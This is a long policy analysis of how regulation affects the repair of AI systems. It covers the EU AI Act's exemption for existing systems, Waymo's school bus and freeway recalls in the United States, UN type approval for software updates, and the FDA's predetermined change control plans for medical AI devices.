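The exemption is in Article 111. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It moved the cut-off for the exemption as well. The law firm Slaughter and May had expected the cut-off to stay at 2 August 2026, which would have left out systems launched during the postponement. These are the current dates, including those in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*:

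| Type of system | On the market before | Must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 | After a significant design change |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | After a significant design change |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | After a significant design change, or by 2 August 2030 if that is sooner |
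| Parts of certain large EU computer systems | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |

Only the first two rows have no final date. A private employer could use an exempt hiring tool indefinitely, as long as nobody significantly changes its design.

The exemption also covers future sales. According to a recital to the Digital Omnibus, a maker that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model to new customers without additional certification. An old hiring tool could therefore compete for years against newer ones whose makers had to comply. This gives companies a reason to launch before the cut-off and then leave the design unchanged.

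The recital says the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", but the article, which is the binding text, refers only to significant changes. Another recital, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that a significant change is essentially the same as a substantial modification.

That equivalence is hard to apply to an old system. Whether a modification is substantial depends partly on what the maker planned in the initial conformity assessment, which an exempt system may never have had. It is also unclear how a change could affect compliance with requirements the system never had to meet. A maker might solve this by voluntarily assessing the system before the cut-off and listing the repairs it expects to make, but the Act does not clearly provide for this.

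### A hiring tool with a known bias

Suppose a company starts selling a tool in March 2027 that ranks job applicants for private employers. In January 2028, the company discovers that the tool gives applicants from one ethnic minority lower scores than equally qualified applicants from other groups. Retraining the model would remove most of the bias.

Retraining and testing would cost €80,000. If the company does nothing, the bias will cost it €150,000 in complaints and lost customers over the tool's remaining life. Bringing the tool under the Act would cost €600,000, because the company has never prepared the documentation or assessment the Act requires.

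If retraining is not a significant design change, the repair saves the company €70,000. If it is, the repair costs €680,000 and the company is better off leaving the bias in place. When the company does not know which applies, and p is the probability that the change counts as significant, the repair pays for itself only if

80,000 + 600,000 × p < 150,000

which means that p must be below about 12%. A company whose lawyers put the chance at one in four would leave the bias alone, even though they think the repair would probably not end the exemption.

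The calculation leaves out the harm to rejected applicants. If that harm came to €1 million, the repair would benefit society even at a cost of €680,000. Discrimination law still applies to an exempt tool, and the threat of lawsuits could raise the company's own cost well above €150,000. The AI Act's exemption matters most when the bias is hard for applicants to detect or prove.

#### Workarounds and repairs by the employer

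An employer might reduce the bias without retraining, for example by lowering the score needed for the shortlist. Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which an employer adjusts the cut-off and scoring weights through settings that the vendor provides. These adjustments leave the code and training data unchanged but may change the system's risks, so it is unclear whether they are a substantial modification.

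If it is, the employer takes over the maker's legal duties for the modified system. This gives the employer a strong reason to leave the settings alone, or to have staff read the rejected applications instead. The Digital Omnibus makes these duties somewhat easier to take over. The original maker must give the employer technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failures, unless the maker had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

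#### When the incentive applies

Changes made before 2 December 2027 do not end the exemption, so a company that finds the bias earlier that year has a reason to repair it before the cut-off. If the company finds it a month after the cut-off, it has a reason to wait. The exemption could lead companies to make some repairs sooner, if they test their products thoroughly before that date.

The incentive is also weaker for a tool intended for public employers. It has to comply by August 2030 anyway, so repairing it in January 2028 would only make the company spend the €600,000 about two and a half years earlier.

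Some companies will not be able to freeze their tools. A hiring tool built on a hosted language model has to move to another model when the provider retires the old one. Schnurr lists replacing the underlying model with a newer version among the unclear cases, at least where the replacement significantly affects accuracy. A forced migration could therefore end the exemption, so it may be worth much less to these companies than to those that run their own models.

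### Should a bias repair count as a significant change?

Under the definition, a change must *affect* compliance, but it does not have to make compliance worse. Read literally, retraining a biased model could count because the improvement affects compliance. Schnurr's examples of changes that may affect compliance include retraining on new data that alters accuracy for different groups of people, as a bias repair is meant to do.

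The EU's general product guide supports a narrower reading. Under the guide, a modification creates a new product only if it changes the original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee, and creates a different hazard or increases the risk. Software repairs are treated as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, includes a similar test of whether an update introduces new or increased risks. A successful bias repair reduces risk, so on this approach it should not count as a change that ends the exemption.

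However, nobody can be certain that a repair has reduced the risk until it has been tested. A hiring model retrained to treat one minority fairly might treat another group worse, just as Wu and colleagues' chest X-ray models performed worse at their original hospitals after retraining. Requiring an assessment makes the company check for this, while the narrow reading lets the company decide whether to check.

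A narrow reading of "substantial modification" could also let a company replace an old system piece by piece, with no single update large enough to count. Schnurr proposes checking periodically whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification, though these checks would add work.

Schnurr nevertheless warns against reading the rule so broadly that companies stop improving their systems, and argues that routine updates should normally fall outside it. The warning is consistent with the evidence from power plants under New Source Review. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules but were not responsible for the paper's conclusions.

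The exemption serves a reasonable purpose, since it gives companies legal certainty and lets customers keep using systems they depend on. Without it, some makers might withdraw an old product that works well because documenting it would cost more than it earns. The drawback is that the exemption lasts only while the design is unchanged, so a repair that changes the design ends it just as a full redesign does.

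The European Commission could remove much of the uncertainty by saying how it would treat repairs. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation draft, covers which systems are high-risk. As of June 2026, the Commission had yet to publish its guidance on substantial modification. Schnurr recommends that this guidance list changes that count as substantial and changes that do not. In the hiring example, guidance that lowered the company's estimate of p from 25% to 5% would make the repair worthwhile without a change in the law.

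### The EU's rule for older medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has a similar exemption. Makers can keep selling many devices approved under the earlier rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, if they don't significantly change the device's design or intended purpose.

In its guidance for makers, the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities work with the Commission, generally treats bug fixes and security updates as non-significant. It also exempts design changes that are part of a corrective action a national authority has assessed and accepted. A maker can therefore repair many known flaws without losing the device's status. Schnurr suggests the group's examples and flowchart as a model for the AI Act.

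Retraining a diagnostic model is harder to fit into these exemptions, because a change to the algorithm can count as significant. A device that loses its exempt status needs a certificate under the new regulation, usually from an outside body. AESIA reports that medical device approval in Spain has taken about 6 to 12 months on average and is now reaching 18 months. A maker with a better model may therefore prefer to save it for the version it is already preparing to certify under the new regulation.

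The medical device rule has two other safeguards that the AI Act's exemption lacks for privately used systems. It sets a final date for full compliance, so makers can postpone it but not avoid it. Makers of older devices must also follow the new regulation's rules on monitoring products and reporting serious incidents, so flaws are more likely to become known.

Medical AI can fall under both the EU AI Act and the medical device rules, because the Act adds to those rules rather than replacing them (Khan and Saeed, 2026, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*). After August 2028, a significant change to an AI device could therefore trigger the Act's requirements on top of a new medical device assessment. The Digital Omnibus may reduce the cost of complying with both. It requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, which AI Act requirements can be limited because other product laws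 already give equivalent protection.

### Changes to general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. Developers must document their models, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks (large-scale harm to the public). A model released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027 whether or not it changes, so this rule gives its developer no reason to leave a flaw in place.

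European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model that its developer trains further as the same model. So retraining to remove a flaw does not by itself create a new model with new duties, though the developer must keep the documentation current.

Schnurr explains that a different company that modifies the model becomes the legal provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use computing power as an indicator of such a change, and the company normally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

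If a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a company that fine-tuned it would reach the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. A fine-tuning run of 10²² operations would be a thousandth of that, so most companies can repair a model's behaviour without taking on these duties. The threshold applies regardless of the training's purpose, so a small run that removes a model's safeguards would fall below it, while a very large run devoted entirely to safety would exceed it.

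This test applies only to the rules for general-purpose models. A company that turns such a model into a hiring tool becomes the maker of a high-risk system even if it does no training.

#### The code of practice and California's SB 53

The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to distinguishing repairs from new capabilities. Developers of the most capable models who sign it give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why their model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to think that something, such as further training or new tools that make the model more capable, has materially undermined that explanation. If the cause is a change they plan to release, they must finish the new risk assessment before releasing it.

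A repair that only lowers risk would not normally trigger an early update under the code, but one that also made the model more capable might. The trigger depends on how the change affects risk rather than on why the developer made it.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain publicly how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

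SB 53 has no separate category for safety repairs, but it requires developers to publish a report rather than get approval. A developer can release a repair and its report on the same day, so the law gives little reason to delay. It does give large developers some reason to define "substantial modification" narrowly, though outsiders can read and criticise the definition.

### Duties to correct a known flaw

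The AI Act does require some repairs. Under Article 20, a maker with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the Act covered the hiring tool in the example and the tool's bias broke those requirements, the company could not leave the tool in service without correcting the bias.

But the old tool is exempt from this duty. The Act therefore requires repairs from companies that have already paid to comply, while giving other companies a reason not to make the same repairs.

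The Digital Omnibus removes one obstacle to fixing bias. It lets makers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases and they apply strict safeguards. This could help the hiring company test its repair. But the new rule expressly creates no obligation to look for or correct bias in systems outside the high-risk requirements.

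Old systems must still follow the Act's bans. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned certain AI systems that can generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose. It also covers other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible, and they lack reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse. A company that learns its image generator is producing such material cannot use the generator's age as a reason not to fix it.

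This duty does not necessarily require retraining. The Digital Omnibus lists filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection among the possible safeguards, so an effective workaround can be enough. What counts as reasonable also depends on how the developer distributes the system, since it has much less control over copies that people have already downloaded.

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must reduce those risks, and the European Commission can require them to take further measures or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These rules could force a developer to fix a flaw that helps people build weapons, but probably not one that makes a model misread invoices.

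SB 53 contains no general duty to repair known flaws. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A promise in the framework to repair certain flaws could therefore become enforceable. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer can leave a flaw in a model without breaking this law if the flaw falls outside the framework and has caused no such incident.

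## Driverless cars in the United States: repairs without prior approval

In Europe, a company that repairs an old AI system may lose its exemption from the AI Act. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, faces no similar risk in the United States, where it can change the software on its whole fleet without asking the federal government first. Waiting for federal approval therefore cannot explain any delay in its repairs. In 2025, Waymo took no more than two months to repair a flaw that made its cars drive past stopped school buses, but some of the cars kept doing so after the repair.

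### Self-certification and recalls

American car makers certify that each of their vehicles meets the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles after they go on sale but does not approve designs beforehand, so there is no certificate from an outside body to renew when the software changes. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. In its filing on the school bus flaw, Waymo did not name any standard that its cars had broken.

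Federal regulators act mainly after a car is sold. A maker that learns of a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, notify owners and repair it free of charge. This counts as a recall even if the maker sends the repair wirelessly as a software update. NHTSA can also investigate, order a recall, and later check whether the repair was good enough.

Some states also require permits. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy driverless cars, and the department's approval to expand the areas or conditions in which they drive. A bug fix usually doesn't change either. But the DMV can restrict a permit when it thinks the cars have become dangerous, as it did with Waymo's in November 2026.

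### An update that caused the flaw

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the flaw to a software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

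This was a regression, and the same easy updating that later carried the repair had spread it across the fleet in a few weeks.

On 22 September a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then passed it before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's monitoring detected this, and the company later identified it as the first known case. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the Atlanta incident. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought there had very likely been other incidents.

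Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and wrote a repair. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to release it immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled update. Waymo validated the repair and began installing it in stages on 5 November, six days after the decision and 44 days after the first known case. The last cars got it on 17 November, 56 days after that case.

Waymo filed the recall after all 3,067 vehicles it covered already had the new software. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed the report on 10 December. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 traffic citations related to the flaw, the last of them on 14 November.

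### Violations after the repair

School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The district could therefore check Waymo's progress itself. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to Waymo on 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

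Some of those five cars may not have had the repair yet, since Waymo was still installing it until 17 November, but that can't explain the later violations. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports another on 1 December, and by mid-January the district's total had reached 24. Five more violations in about eight weeks is roughly 0.6 a week, less than half the earlier rate. The real improvement was probably smaller, because schools were closed for part of that time.

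#### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the later violations had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for an Austin bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, reports that the car's software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

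The software had stopped the car correctly, so the November repair may have worked in this case. Preventing the violation would have required better training for the assistants or a rule that their answers can't override a visible stop arm.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Koopman doubts that Waymo's explanation covered the whole problem. Waymo described cars that yielded and then set off too early, but he points out that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or slowed. Education Week (2026) gives his doubt some support. It reports that Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, which suggests that at least one happened before the August release. If so, fixing that release's fault could not have been enough.

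#### The request to stop driving at school times

Austin's schools had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo declined. According to the district's police chief, whom Koopman quotes, the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. It also said that its performance had materially improved since the update.

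Those hours total more than eight a day and include much of the morning and evening rush, so the workaround would have been expensive. The expense may have influenced Waymo, but the company did not give it as a reason. Koopman suggests cheaper options, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops at the scheduled times or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading.

#### NHTSA's second investigation

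On 3 December 2025, NHTSA demanded records of every incident, every relevant software change since March 2020, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) warned of fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer.

Eleven months later, on 6 November 2026, the agency opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and the agency wants to know what caused them.

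This may be less bad than it sounds. The flawed release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair. The period since then is much longer, and schools and reporters were by then looking for violations. The total number of incidents is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

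Waymo did not need NHTSA's approval for the repair, so the agency's formal review of whether it worked began almost a year after Waymo had installed it. NHTSA had not reached a conclusion by early December 2026.

### Two other Waymo recalls

Waymo sometimes responded faster to other flaws in 2026, mainly because it restricted where the cars could drive while it worked on the software.

| Flaw | Vehicles | First event in the filing | Restriction on driving | Software repair |
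|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | None | 5–17 November 2025, after 44 to 56 days |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | On freeways, after reviews that began on 20 April, and again from 19 May | 16–29 June 2026, after 66 to 79 days |
| Driving into flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | The same day | Still in development when Waymo filed in May |

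The flood recall began when one empty car detected water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company responded that day by keeping its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It could do this with map changes and weather controls, without first working out how to make the software stop for deep water.

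The freeway recall resembles the school bus case more closely. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last of the fleet had received the update.

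This repair did not work either. Between 1 October and 9 November there were 11 more incidents in closed lanes, though no collisions or injuries (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo then recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet, and had no software repair ready by the end of the month. It separately recalled the same fleet because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a flaw it had already repaired before filing the recall.

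#### California's order

On 11 November, without waiting for the new repair, the California DMV restricted Waymo's permit, barring its cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the incidents in May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has effectively corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets, where the order did not apply, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

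California now in effect requires prior approval for repairs to Waymo's freeway driving. Waymo can still install any software, but it can't use it on the state's freeways until the DMV is satisfied. A company that expects such an order has more reason to test repairs thoroughly before release and to restrict its own cars early.

### Type approval and UN Regulation 156

Most of Europe, Japan and several other countries use type approval, in which a government authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker can sell it. This creates a problem when an update changes something the authority approved. The UN's Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, sets rules for handling such updates, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not take part in this system.

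The regulation first requires the maker to have a software update management system, meaning a set of procedures for planning, checking and recording updates. An authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker must then:

1. identify which vehicles will receive it and check that it works with their existing software and hardware;
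2. assess whether it affects any approved system, or adds or changes functions that were not there at approval;
3. record the result, so that the authority can inspect it later;
4. if the update does affect the approval, go back to the authority before releasing it.

In the last case, the authority may decide that the existing approval still covers the vehicle, extend the approval, or require a new one, possibly with more tests. An extension or new approval changes an identification number for the approved software, so inspectors can tell which version a car should have. Updates that don't affect the approval need no new permission. If an installation fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

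A repair to how a driverless car behaves around school buses would probably affect an approved feature, since obeying traffic law is central to what an authority would assess. Waymo's cars received 12 citations related to the flaw in the 51 days from 25 September to 14 November. At that rate, if the authority had taken 30 days to approve Waymo's November repair, the wait might have meant about seven more. During that time, the authority might have noticed that the repair did not cover every kind of violation in the videos, or asked about the remote assistants.

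Type approval might also have stopped the August release, but this is less certain. Waymo had changed how its software predicted other road users, not the rule about school buses. A maker could in good faith have classified that change as not affecting the approved feature, and then no authority would have reviewed it before release.

### Comparing the two systems

Waymo's recalls show that a company can try to repair a driverless fleet within weeks when it needs no approval. But quick repairs can fail. Violations continued after both the school bus update and the June freeway update. Waymo could also correct a failed repair quickly, but only once it knew that the repair had failed and why.

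Waymo was fast partly because it needed no federal approval, but also because it owns every affected car, so it had no customers to persuade or workshop visits to arrange. A maker that had sold the same cars to the public would have found the repair harder to install under the same rules. Prior approval does not always make repairs slow, as the order to change the A320's software came 29 days after the incident.

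A handful of recalls is too little evidence to show which regulatory system is safer. They all come from one company, and there is no similar fleet under type approval for comparison. The number of known violations depends heavily on who is looking for them, and a district without cameras on its buses might have found none. A company that readily reports its flaws will also have more recalls than one that doesn't.

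Waymo's violation rate is difficult to compare with that of human drivers. Koopman divides Waymo's 24 violations in Austin by a local fleet of about 200 cars, which gives about 12 per 100 cars, and estimates the rate for human drivers at around 1 per 100. But a robotaxi may spend far more of the day on the road than a private car and so meet more school buses. Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a fairer measure, but calculating it would require the encounter counts that NHTSA requested from Waymo and equivalent figures for human drivers.

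Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which may well be true of the fleet as a whole. Koopman objects that most of the miles behind such claims were driven with earlier software versions. A maker that can replace its software every few weeks can repair flaws quickly, but it has less driving experience with the version now on the road.

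## Approving future changes in advance: the FDA's change control plans

A company that retrains a diagnostic model usually needs a new FDA clearance before it can sell the updated version, whereas Waymo can update its cars without prior federal approval. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is a compromise between these two approaches. When a maker applies to sell a device, it can include a plan describing the changes it expects to make later and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without another application.

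The FDA introduced the idea of change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019, and Congress authorised them in December 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The agency issued draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. It reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Plans are optional, as officials explained in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for device makers. A company can still apply separately for each change.

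### What a plan contains

A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the tests will control the risks.

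The FDA recommends that makers list only a limited number of specific changes. These can include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from more types of scanner, and improving results for a particular group of patients. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

The plan should also state whether all customers will get the same update. This allows retraining for individual hospitals, which Wu and colleagues had said the 510(k) rules did not permit. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the hospitals where it applies. A plan can also cover a model that updates automatically, but Healthcare Dive reported that as of November 2024 the FDA had not authorised any such device.

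### From new data to a new version

Another of the FDA's examples is software for intensive care units that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that it still catches nearly as many real emergencies. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original version catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most three percentage points. An update would then go through these steps:

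1. The maker collects new patient recordings in the way the protocol describes, and sets some of them aside for testing.
2. It retrains the model on the rest.
3. It tests the new version on the reserved recordings and compares it with both the original device and the latest version.
4. If false alarms have fallen significantly and the loss of sensitivity is within the limit, the maker records the results in its own files and updates the instructions for users.
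5. It releases the new version, tells users about it, and monitors how it performs.

Comparing each update with the original device prevents small losses from adding up. If each update were compared only with the version before it, five updates could lose two points each without breaking a three-point limit, and the software would end up catching only 80% of emergencies.

If the new version fails, the maker must record the failure and must not release the change. Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that the maker can run the test again if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as faulty test equipment. Otherwise hospitals keep the old version and its false alarms. The maker can presumably collect more data and retrain again under the plan, or it can apply to the FDA in the ordinary way.

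A maker that departs from its plan usually needs a new application, even if the plan listed the change. In the FDA's ventilator example, a maker has to establish the right answers by a different method from the one in its protocol, so it cannot release the update under the plan. If it released the update anyway, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA could have it seized.

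### The Fibresolve update

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised Fibresolve and its change control plan in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under that plan.

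Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 combines the original model with a second one that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF, from two American centres. Specialists had settled each diagnosis in discussion and had surgical tissue for 95% of the patients. The plan required version 2 to meet version 1's targets of a sensitivity (the share of IPF cases detected) above 30% and a specificity (the share of other patients correctly cleared) above 80%. The researchers also had to show that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

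| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans, the kind Fibresolve is meant for | Sensitivity | 55.0% (22 of 40) | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| The same 137 | Specificity | 82.5% (80 of 97) | 84.5% (82 of 97) |

Version 2 passed, and across all 300 patients its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher than version 1's (95% interval −1.2 to 9.1) and its specificity 1.4 points higher (−0.5 to 3.7). The two versions disagreed about ten patients. The totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

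A new version can also pass under a plan without being better than the old one. With a 10-point margin, a version that found slightly fewer cases than version 1 could probably have passed too. The update did not fix the tool's clearest known weakness. Both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF cases among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well.

The company had already used the same 300 patients to validate version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is therefore not a new, independent validation. They also have a stake in the result, since they write that they developed Fibresolve, and IMVARIA is among their affiliations.

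They say that adding such an improvement to an authorised product could take years under the earlier rules, and that the plan substantially shortened the process. This may be true, but they don't say when version 2 was ready or when it reached hospitals. An ordinary 510(k) review takes less than five months on average, so a delay of years would have to include other work. Part of the time saved, by their account, comes from testing on existing patients' data instead of running a new clinical study, but an ordinary application can sometimes rely on existing data too, as ScreenPoint's did for Transpara.

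### How many devices have plans

Most makers have not used the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 (5.4%) had a plan and that the first dated from the third quarter of 2023.

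The share may be low partly because plans were new and makers had only draft guidance for most of that period. A company with an older device also has to submit a new 510(k) to add a plan, so it may wait until it needs to submit one for another reason. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience had got plans authorised, and concluded that unidentified barriers were holding others back.

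There seems to be no public count of the updates that makers have released under their plans. Makers do not submit an application to the FDA for these updates, so the updates do not appear in its clearance database. Fibresolve version 2 is a documented example, but one case is not enough to establish how often makers with plans update their models.

### Whether plans make repairs faster

There is not yet good evidence that change control plans get improvements to users sooner. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. This is a reasonable prediction, but the white paper does not measure any delay. The law firm Ropes & Gray is more doubtful, noting that a plan takes substantial work at the start and that it remains to be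 seen whether changes will reach users sooner.

For each update, a plan can save the maker at most roughly the fee, the work of preparing an application and the wait for a decision. The maker still has to do the testing, because the FDA wants it to produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted. To measure the saving, an investigator would need to know when each retrained model was ready and when users got it, ideally for the same company's devices with and without plans.

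But the maker has to pay for the plan before it knows whether it will use it. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a plan adds $150,000 to the cost of the first application and saves $60,000 on each update it covers. The maker recovers the cost after three updates. If it expects to release six updates but the plan would cover only two, the maker is better off without the plan. Makers rarely report retraining their devices, so many may not expect to use a plan often enough to recover its cost.

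The review of the plan can also take several rounds. One participant in the FDA's webinar who had been through the process described going back and forth with the reviewers over successive drafts. If the FDA and the maker cannot agree on the plan, the maker can withdraw it and the FDA may still authorise the device.

A plan also does not require a maker to repair anything, and the FDA does not treat a failure to make the listed changes as a breach. If makers mostly leave models unchanged because better accuracy brings in little money, as Wu and colleagues suggest, cheaper approval will help only with repairs that were already almost worth making.

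### Flaws that nobody foresaw

A maker cannot list the repair for a flaw it has not discovered, which is the obvious objection to approving changes in advance. The FDA's examples show that these plans can be narrow. A maker of software for examining skin lesions may plan to support more smartphones, but that plan does not let it add a thermal camera. A maker whose software checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays may plan to retrain it to catch more misplaced tubes, but needs a new application to have it look for collapsed lungs.

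This matters less for retraining than it may seem. The maker of the feeding tube software only needs to predict that its model will miss some misplaced tubes and that more data will help, not which tubes it will miss. A plan to improve sensitivity can cover many specific flaws that nobody knew about when the FDA authorised it. Many other unforeseen repairs, including most security patches and corrections that restore the original specification, need no application.

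Some flaws still fall outside both groups, for instance if the repair requires a kind of input that the plan does not mention. The maker can ask the FDA to amend the plan. This requires another application, but the FDA says it will focus on what has changed, and the maker may be able to use a Special 510(k), a shorter application for changes to a company's own device. The maker still cannot release the repair until the FDA authorizes the amended plan, so for a single urgent flaw, amending the plan is unlikely to be much faster than applying to change the device. Amending the plan makes more sense if the maker expects to need similar repairs again.

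Device makers had wanted to use the Special 510(k) to set up new plans as well, but the FDA refused. Jessica Paulsen, one of its digital health officials, said in the webinar that this could be difficult because reviewers need so much information. The industry association AdvaMed has also objected to the guidance, calling it "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for such plans, according to BioWorld's *Advamed AI policy document criticizes FDA's AI PCCP guidance*.

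The FDA could accept broader plans, which would cover more unforeseen flaws. But the less a plan specifies, the less the agency knows about what it is approving. The FDA says more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes, but that testing again raises the maker's costs.

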